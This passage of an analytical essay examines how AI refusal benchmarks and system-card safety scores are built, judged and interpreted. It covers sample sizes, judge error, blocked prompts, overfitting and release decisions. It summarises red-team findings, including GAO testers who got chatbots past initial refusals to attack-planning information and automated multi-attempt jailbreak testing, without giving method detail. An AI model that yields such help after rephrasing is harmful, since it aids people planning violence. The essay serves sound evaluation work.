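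Keeping a test private also makes it harder to check. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) argues for public reporting of standardised safety tests, partly because outsiders can't corroborate the results of closed ones. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, for instance, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. A reader can't see whether the requests were clearly harmful or whether the judge assessed the responses correctly.

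Publishing part of the set lets outsiders inspect those prompts and rubrics and rerun that part, but they still have to assume that the private part is of the same quality. Delayed publication is better in this respect. Knight and colleagues plan to release their private prompts later, which will let anyone audit the old scores. Until then, a tester could let an independent reviewer read a random sample of the private prompts and responses.

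The other objection is that private prompts don't stay private, because testing a commercial model requires sending them to the developer's servers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. Anthropic says it gives external evaluators access with settings that prevent storage. These promises help, but outsiders can't easily verify them, and they don't cover developers who haven't made them.

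Testers can limit the exposure of private prompts by sending only part of the set in each round and replacing the prompts they used. Open models don't have this problem, because testers can run them on their own computers.

### How many requests, wordings and runs

Suppose a tester has 300 harmful requests, writes five wordings of each, runs every wording three times and uses two judges:

300 × 5 × 3 = 4,500 responses

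4,500 × 2 = 9,000 verdicts

Testing one harmless counterpart per request just as thoroughly doubles the number of responses and verdicts. Running each counterpart once in a single wording adds only 300 responses and 600 verdicts, but it misses harmless requests that the model refuses only in other wordings.

The 4,500 responses carry much less information about new requests than 4,500 separate requests would, because answers to the same request tend to be alike. If p is the average unsafe-answer rate, N the number of requests, m the number of answers to each and ρ the correlation between two answers to the same request, the standard error is

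SE = √{[p(1 − p)/N] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]}

The table uses an unsafe-answer rate of 5% and an assumed correlation of 0.5.

| Requests | Answers per request | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 15 | 4,500 | 0.9 |
| 900 | 5 | 4,500 | 0.6 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 | 0.3 |

Collecting fifteen times as many responses to the same 300 requests lowers the standard error by only about a quarter. For a precise average, the money is better spent on new requests, though each needs an author and a reviewer, while another run needs only computing time. The five wordings are instead meant to find the union rate, and the repeated runs show how much of that rate could be due to chance.

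New requests matter even more when a model gives no unsafe answers at all. If its true unsafe-answer rate is p, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent requests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. A model with a perfect score may therefore still help with one such request in every hundred. (This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.3%.) A convenient approximation is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

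Extra wordings and runs don't lower the upper bound on the unsafe-answer rate from 3/300 to 3/4,500, because there are still only 300 independent requests. If half of them are kept private, the bound for a perfect score on that half rises to 2%. Each half also has to be large enough to detect overfitting. With 150 requests in each and an unsafe-answer rate of about 5%, the gap between the halves has to reach roughly 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

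The bound also assumes that the judge catches every unsafe answer. If the judge misses a tenth of them, the true unsafe rate could be as high as about 1.1% even when none of 300 answers is flagged.

### Checking the judge and counting blocked prompts

When a rubric is written for one request, the judge doesn't have to decide in general terms what counts as harm. The score should therefore depend less on how the judge's instructions are phrased, although Knight and colleagues did not test this. But an expert has to write four to seven questions for every harmful prompt.

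FORTRESS uses three judges, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and takes the majority verdict on each question. Knight and colleagues compared these majority verdicts with human labels. In the table, precision is the share of the judges' yes verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's yes verdicts that the judges also gave.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
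| o3 | 89.8% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Majority of the three | 92.0% | 93.9% |

The majority vote of the three judges raised fewer false alarms than o3 alone but missed more harm. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were practically equal (92.98 and 92.90). A panel triples the judging cost, so o3 alone would have been the better choice for a tester concerned mainly with missed harm. A stronger reason to use the panel is that all three judges are also among the models tested, and a majority vote keeps any one of them from deciding its own score.

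The human labels date from when the experts wrote the prompts, so they measure the judges' accuracy on responses from early 2025. Models released since then may write differently, and Fiedler's results show that a judge's error rates can differ between models, so each round of testing needs a new sample of human labels.

A larger problem is that Scale AI's leaderboard gives a harmful prompt a risk score of 0 if the provider's filter blocks it, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A service that blocked every prompt would get a perfect result on both measures. If a service blocks five of 100 harmless prompts and its model refuses two more, the reported over-refusal rate is 2%, but users get no help with 7%. A test should count every block as a refusal by the service, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, and count the model's own refusals separately.

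Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. It chose these setups to match what a determined misuser could access. The index therefore compares whole services with bare models, so an open model could rank below a commercial one either because it is worse at refusing or because the commercial one has a filter. The launch article separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model. A buyer who plans to run an open model behind a filter needs that breakdown more than the ranking.

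### One combined score or several

The Safety Index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of compliance on harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusal because of the severity of the harms. A weighted mean can hide large differences, however. Suppose that refusal counts twice as much as compliance:

Model A: (2 × 98% + 70%) / 3 = 88.7%

Model B: (2 × 90% + 86%) / 3 = 88.7%

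Model A fails to refuse 2% of the harmful requests and model B 10%, but model A refuses more than twice as many harmless requests. A bank and a hospital might reasonably choose different models, and the combined score doesn't help either of them decide. Artificial Analysis also publishes a chart of the refusal rate alone, which partly addresses this problem. Canesse and colleagues avoid it by never combining their two scores.

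A ranking by risk alone has the opposite fault. On Scale AI's leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.6, with margins of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 13.0. The newest models look no safer by this measure than one more than two years old, but the older model also refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. A fair comparison needs both the risk score and the refusal rate on harmless prompts for all four models.

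Four of the five tests in the Safety Index are public, including versions of FORTRESS and of the OR-Bench set by Cui and colleagues, so developers can train on them. The fifth, the company's own, checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. If a model's refusal rate is much higher on the public tests than on the fifth, the cause could be overfitting or the fifth test's harder prompts.

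### When to retire a prompt set

A test that is hard to fit at its release gets easier as prompts leak and developers learn its style. The HELM Safety results still include HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, and XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, although both are saturated. Testers can avoid later arguments about whether a popular benchmark still works by announcing a rule for withdrawing it in advance. The rule could be a date, a limit on how many times each private prompt may be sent to a developer, or the point at which the best five models become statistically indistinguishable.

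Other kinds of AI benchmark already replace their contents regularly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of models that make decisions, removing WildGuardTest, a safety test, because it was saturated and raising the share of private data from 25% to 45%. It also added a test of whether models change their answers when the same question is worded differently. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved 60% of its general capability index to private questions or held-out answers and dropped saturated and public questions from one component test. By comparison, the Safety Index relies heavily on public material.

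Replacing prompts breaks the comparison with older scores. A tester can preserve it by keeping some private requests in both versions and estimating how difficult each request is. The Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS fits to its HarmBench and XSTest results, does this with

P(correct response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ describes the model and z the difficulty of the request. A model with θ = 3 has an 88% chance of responding correctly to a request with z = 1, a 73% chance with z = 2 and a 50% chance with z = 3.

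The shared requests put both versions on the same scale, so a model doesn't look less safe just because it faces harder new requests. The method fails if the shared requests leak. Newer models would then do unusually well on them, which would make the new requests look harder and the models look better than they are. The method also can't place a model that gets the same result on every request, as one of the 81 models did on HarmBench, because no finite θ fits those results.

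### A minimum report

A reader needs at least the entries below to interpret a refusal score. The example is invented and describes the 300-request test above, with one harmless counterpart per request.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Harms covered and left out | Fraud, weapons and violence; no copyright or hacking |
| Requests after merging near-duplicates | 300 harmful, 300 harmless |
| Source and dates | Written by experts in June 2026; withdrawn in December 2027 |
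| Public and private | 150 harmful requests each; developer agreed not to store prompts |
| Model and setting | Exact version, system prompt, template, reasoning mode, filters, temperature, token limit |
| Wordings and runs | Five wordings, three runs each; harmless requests once |
| Harmful requests, original wording, first run | 270 refused by the model, 4 blocked by the service, 18 safe answers, 6 unsafe answers, 2 missing |
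| Unsafe-answer rate | 2.0% (95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%) |
| Unsafe answers, public and private | 2 of 150 and 4 of 150 |
| Union rate | 5.3% over five wordings, one run each |
| Harmless requests | 12 refused by the model, 3 blocked by the service, 282 answered, 3 missing |
| Judge | Exact version and instructions; error rates against human labels for each wording |
| Developer's use of public prompts | Sets used in training or to choose between versions, or "unknown" |

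## Deciding what a published refusal score supports

When a developer reports that a model responded safely to 96% or 99% of harmful requests, most readers want to know whether the model will help people do harm. They can infer this from the score only if five premises hold: the prompts represent the harms of concern, the test format matches how people use the model, the judge classifies responses correctly, the developer has not fitted the model to the prompts, and refusing is what prevents the harm.

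### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their results

Developers publish these scores in system cards, which they release with a new model to describe how they tested it. In the cards for two 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the main results on harmful requests come from internal prompts, not from public sets such as HarmBench.

The main measure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is the share of harmful requests where the response did not facilitate the harm. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it is the share of conversations where the model's response and actions stayed within OpenAI's safety policies. Both are closer to one minus the unsafe-answer rate than to a refusal rate. A safe alternative therefore counts as a success, but the scores depend more on the judge, because harm is harder to recognise than a refusal.

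Anthropic tests 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports results for two configurations. One is the model alone, reached through the API (the interface for software developers) with no system prompt. The other is the model with the system prompt of the claude.ai chat product. Neither includes the real-time classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in production.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
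|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

OpenAI's older tests had become largely saturated, so it now reports results on conversations drawn from real use, in a set built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also tests the model without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-6 Astra performed as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

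Anthropic and OpenAI keep changing their tests. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards, and OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards. The newest card's results for older models are therefore a better guide to trends than the scores in earlier cards.

### Whether the prompts represent the harms

The best argument for internal prompts is that developers can see what people really ask. A production conversation is a better guide to misuse than an AdvBench command full of alarming words. But OpenAI selected difficult conversations rather than a random sample of harmful requests, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in use.

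Testing on prompts that older models failed also favours the new model. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all harmful requests, but on different ones. A test built from the first model's failures will make the second look much safer. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its fixed set of adversarial prompts, which other models generated to defeat earlier GPT models, and says the earlier models' lower scores were expected.

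A score's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks with this in mind in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only for risks that were already well understood, 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. Of the benchmarks, 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction.

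To bring scores closer to real risk, Yu and colleagues propose weighting each category by how common it is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula to their inputs. Its last two values differ from the paper's (1.15% and 0.12%), which do not follow from the formula.

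| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.0011% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.0069% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. An unweighted average doesn't show that difference in frequency. However, the formula counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, and it assumes that the model responds to real requests in a category as it does to the test prompts. It also leaves out severity. Self-harm ranks lowest in the table, yet one bad answer there could contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity, which makes the result more relevant to decisions but requires someone to assign a number to the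 severity of each harm.

Outside testers who write their own scenarios can get results very different from a developer's. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers working with CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025, posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. The chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses. Those products have since changed, and the scenarios covered only one kind of harm, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Still, it suggests that a model can score well on a developer's broad list of prompts but poorly on a narrow list that matters a great deal.

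### Whether the test matches use

A product can be less safe than the model it is built on, so a test of the model alone does not set a lower limit on the product's safety. The filters a real service adds should only make the model safer, but customers also put models inside agent software, which can sharply raise the unsafe-answer rate, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the chemistry tests by Lee, Sriram and Erichson.

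A refusal score based on single requests also doesn't measure how a model behaves in long conversations. On single requests about child safety, Opus 5 responded safely 100% of the time through the API. In longer conversations, where a simulated user pursued a goal over several turns, it behaved appropriately throughout in 86% (±4 points), or 99% with the claude.ai system prompt. The two tests use different standards, because one bad reply fails a whole conversation, but multi-turn conversations are part of how people use chatbots. Anthropic advises developers who build on the API to add safeguards comparable to its own system prompt where minors or malicious users may be present.

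Testing only the complete service has the opposite weakness, because one safeguard can hide the failure of another. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. It reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that versions with the full production safeguards refused every request on one of its biology tests. An early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused, unlike the earlier GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

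A reader who saw only the score for the full service would have seen 100% both before and after the repair. Whether that matters depends on how reliable the classifiers are, but having two working safeguards is clearly better than relying on one without knowing it. The second 100% also doesn't show whether the repair extends to other kinds of request, because OpenAI knew by then which behaviour SecureBio had found.

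### What outsiders cannot check

A developer is in some ways the best judge of its model's answers, because it knows its own policies, employs specialists in each area and can read the transcripts. Anthropic's specialists read the transcripts for Opus 5 and described faults that the percentages don't show, such as answers about illegal drugs that gave more practical detail than was justified.

When a company judges answers by its own policy, the score measures compliance with that policy. If the company starts allowing a type of request it used to forbid, its score can rise with no change in the model. Readers may also disagree with the policy itself. To know whether they do, they would need to see the prompts and a sample of responses, and the companies publish neither in full for the main tests.

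Internal prompts make accidental contamination less likely, since a web crawl can't pick up unpublished text, but the developer can still fit the model to its own test. It trains the model, chooses between versions of it and has a strong incentive to train on the kinds of conversation that earlier models handled badly. Guard models have performed much worse on new prompts than on public ones, and outsiders can't check for a similar drop between a company's internal prompts and new ones of the same difficulty.

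OpenAI's tests against adversarial prompts partly address overfitting. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rates were high on the sets as a whole, which is better evidence than high rates on familiar attacks alone. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether the model refused unfamiliar attacks less often.

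Outsiders therefore have to trust that the prompts are clearly harmful, that the judge's error rates are low and similar across models, that training did not draw on the test, and that the company would have reported the result whichever way it came out. Independent testers such as SecureBio can check some of this with their own prompts, but they depend on the developer for early access. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving early access and delivering its final report.

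### Whether refusing prevents the harm

After a refusal, some people will give up, while others will rephrase the request, try another model or search the web. The harm prevented is the difference between the harm a person does after a refusal and the harm they would have done with an answer, and no refusal benchmark measures that difference.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each chatbot's safeguards responded, for example by denying requests, removing information or suspending the account. Each chatbot still went on to provide, in under 12 hours, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

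These GAO tests are strong evidence that an initial refusal does not guarantee a safe outcome. GAO ran only one scenario on each chatbot, so we can't use the results to estimate how often chatbots fail. We also can't use them to rank the companies, because two chatbots got a scenario about explosives and two got one about the electrical grid, and GAO identifies the results only by letter.

It is also hard to tell how much the chatbots added. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison with people who had the same goal but no chatbot. Even so, GAO is most concerned that this help could make someone more dangerous if they lack the skill or patience to assemble the information themselves.

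The tests also show that it matters whether individual responses or whole conversations are counted. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. By that count, 99.1% of the responses were acceptable, yet GAO considered the information from the conversation as a whole viable for an attack. OpenAI and GAO may have applied different standards, but under either standard a conversation can be harmful even when a high share of its responses are acceptable. Brinsa, a commentator who runs an advisory company, adds that the products have changed since the tests.

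A measure that requires every attempt to fail better reflects this threat. In one of its tests, OpenAI lets an automated attacker make n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model had a 99% chance of withstanding each attempt independently, its chance of withstanding 100 attempts would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher, but the single-attempt score alone isn't enough to calculate it.

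Refusals can still be harmful. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes explained a refusal at such length that the explanation could have given the user harmful help. In conversations about self-harm, the safest response is often to keep talking and try to calm the situation, but a test that rewards only refusals would penalise that response.

### Four uses of the same score

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the reader wants to do with the score.

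| Use | What the score has to establish | What the reader needs besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Catching regressions | The new version does worse than the old one on these requests | Results for both versions on identical prompts, settings and judge |
| Ranking models | One model is safer than another | A common test, a judge that is equally accurate on all the models, and over-refusal rates |
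| Deciding on release | The remaining risk is acceptable | How common and how severe the harms are, and tests of the complete service under attack |
| Showing compliance | The model meets a rule's requirement | A measure that fits the rule, and independent verification |

Catching regressions needs the least evidence. The prompts don't have to represent real misuse, because they only need to show whether something that worked has stopped working. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions of the model, the errors largely cancel. A public or saturated set is still useful, even if the developer has trained on it, since a fall from 100% is easy to see. OpenAI checks new models for regressions by rerunning jailbreaks found in earlier testing. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October update card, also repeats most of the safety categories from the September card, so readers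 can notice a decline.

Errors cancel less easily in a ranking, because one developer may have trained on prompts that another did not, and the judge may be more accurate on some models than on others. Scores from two companies' own cards are useless for ranking their models. Anthropic's 96.34% comes from a broad list of harmful requests, while OpenAI's main scores come from conversations it chose because they were hard. A buyer needs a test that someone else ran on all the models, such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. Even then, the average may not be reliable, and Gringras's study of agent software left that question open.

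A higher rank may also reflect general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. A refusal prevents as much harm whether it comes from safety training or from a better understanding of the request, but greater capability also makes the remaining unsafe answers more useful to a criminal. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 is far better at its tasks than GPT-2 and can also produce dangerous material that GPT-2 could not. A model with an unsafe-answer rate of 2% can therefore be more dangerous than a weaker model with a rate of 5%.

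A decision on release depends on the absolute level of risk. One way to set out the calculation is

expected harm = Σ_k (harmful requests of type k) × (unsafe-answer rate for k) × (average harm per unsafe answer)

A refusal test measures only how often a model answers the test prompts unsafely, not how many harmful requests it receives or how much harm its answers do. At Opus 5's 1.46% unsafe-answer rate on claude.ai, a million harmful requests like those in the test would produce about 14,600 unsafe answers. That might be tolerable if most of them gave easily found facts, but unacceptable if even one gave decisive help with a weapon. An estimate of the average harm should count only what an answer adds to what the person could have got elsewhere.

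For the gravest harms, a refusal rate over a broad list of prompts is nearly irrelevant, and developers use other evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on dangerous capabilities, threat models and safeguards, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including containment during research, blocking and monitoring. For Opus 5, Anthropic hired outside testers to attack its safeguards against criminal hacking. One firm completed one of the set tasks in roughly 100 hours, and two others completed none. These results are better evidence than a refusal rate of how the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker, though the tests used an earlier version of the model and covered only a few tasks.

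Showing compliance can require all the evidence needed for a release decision, in a form that a sceptical outsider can verify. A company can check its own prompts and transcripts when deciding on release, but a regulator that relies on the company's summary can't, and the company has an interest in the result. The measure also has to match the rule's wording. A rule about harmful help, for example, would need an unsafe-answer rate rather than a refusal rate. Anthropic states that it has a compliance framework for regimes that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A refusal score could be evidence within such a framework, but it can't show compliance by itself unless the rule requires only that score.

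Some rules may only require a developer to run a test and publish the result, and a truthful report of a poor test would satisfy them. A rule that sets a minimum score needs a much better test, because it gives every developer a reason to tune models to that test. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. A regulator that sets a minimum score would therefore need held-out prompts and the power to replace them.

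### Working through one figure

Opus 5's score of 96.34% is a useful example because Anthropic gives more context for it than many developers do. A reader can begin with six questions.

1. What did Anthropic count? Responses that did not facilitate the requested harm, so the figure implies an unsafe-answer rate of 3.66%, or about one request in 27.
2. What did it test? The model through the API, without a system prompt or production safeguards. The figure combines results with the model's reasoning ("thinking") on and off.
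3. Which requests did it use? Internal ones in 16 policy areas and seven languages, each consisting of a single message.
4. Who judged the responses? The results section gives no error rates for the judge and refers readers to the Claude Sonnet 5 card for most of the method.
5. Could the model have been fitted to the requests? An outsider can't tell.
6. How did an older model do on the same test? Opus 4.8 scored 97.46%.

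Anthropic describes the two models as broadly comparable, but the unsafe-answer rate rose from 2.54% to 3.66%, an increase of 1.12 percentage points, or 44%. The refusal rate on harmless requests also fell, from 0.35% to 0.09%, so Opus 5 may simply be more willing to answer. Anthropic attributes the model's lower score mainly to answers about illegal substances and disordered eating that occasionally gave too much practical detail.

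The next thing to check is whether chance could explain the difference. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.16 points. If this is a 95% margin from the usual formula, the number of responses was about

n = 1.96² × 0.9634 × 0.0366 / 0.0016² ≈ 53,000

The margin for Opus 5 on claude.ai, where thinking is always on, implies about 28,000 responses. That is roughly half of the 53,000, as one would expect if answers with thinking on and off were counted as separate, independent trials. But if the same requests appeared in all seven languages and both thinking settings, the 53,000 responses would come from only about 3,800 different requests. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same request, the margin would be about ±0.44 points. The 1.12-point gap between the two models would then have a margin of about ±0.57 points, and chance alone would still not readily produce a gap that large.

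The judge is a bigger source of uncertainty. If it caught every unsafe answer but wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, the true unsafe-answer rate would be (0.0366 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 1.7%. If it never flagged a safe answer but missed 30% of the unsafe ones, the true rate would be 5.2%. These rates differ by a factor of three, although both judges would be fairly good compared with those in studies that have measured judge errors.

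The figure is therefore fairly good evidence that, on Anthropic's own test, the bare model became somewhat more likely to give harmful help than its predecessor. It doesn't show how Claude compares with GPT-6 Astra or how often people get harmful help from Claude. A company that plans to build on the API should still start from 96.34% rather than the higher claude.ai figure, because its product won't have the claude.ai system prompt. It should then test its own system prompt on the requests it expects, including in longer conversations.
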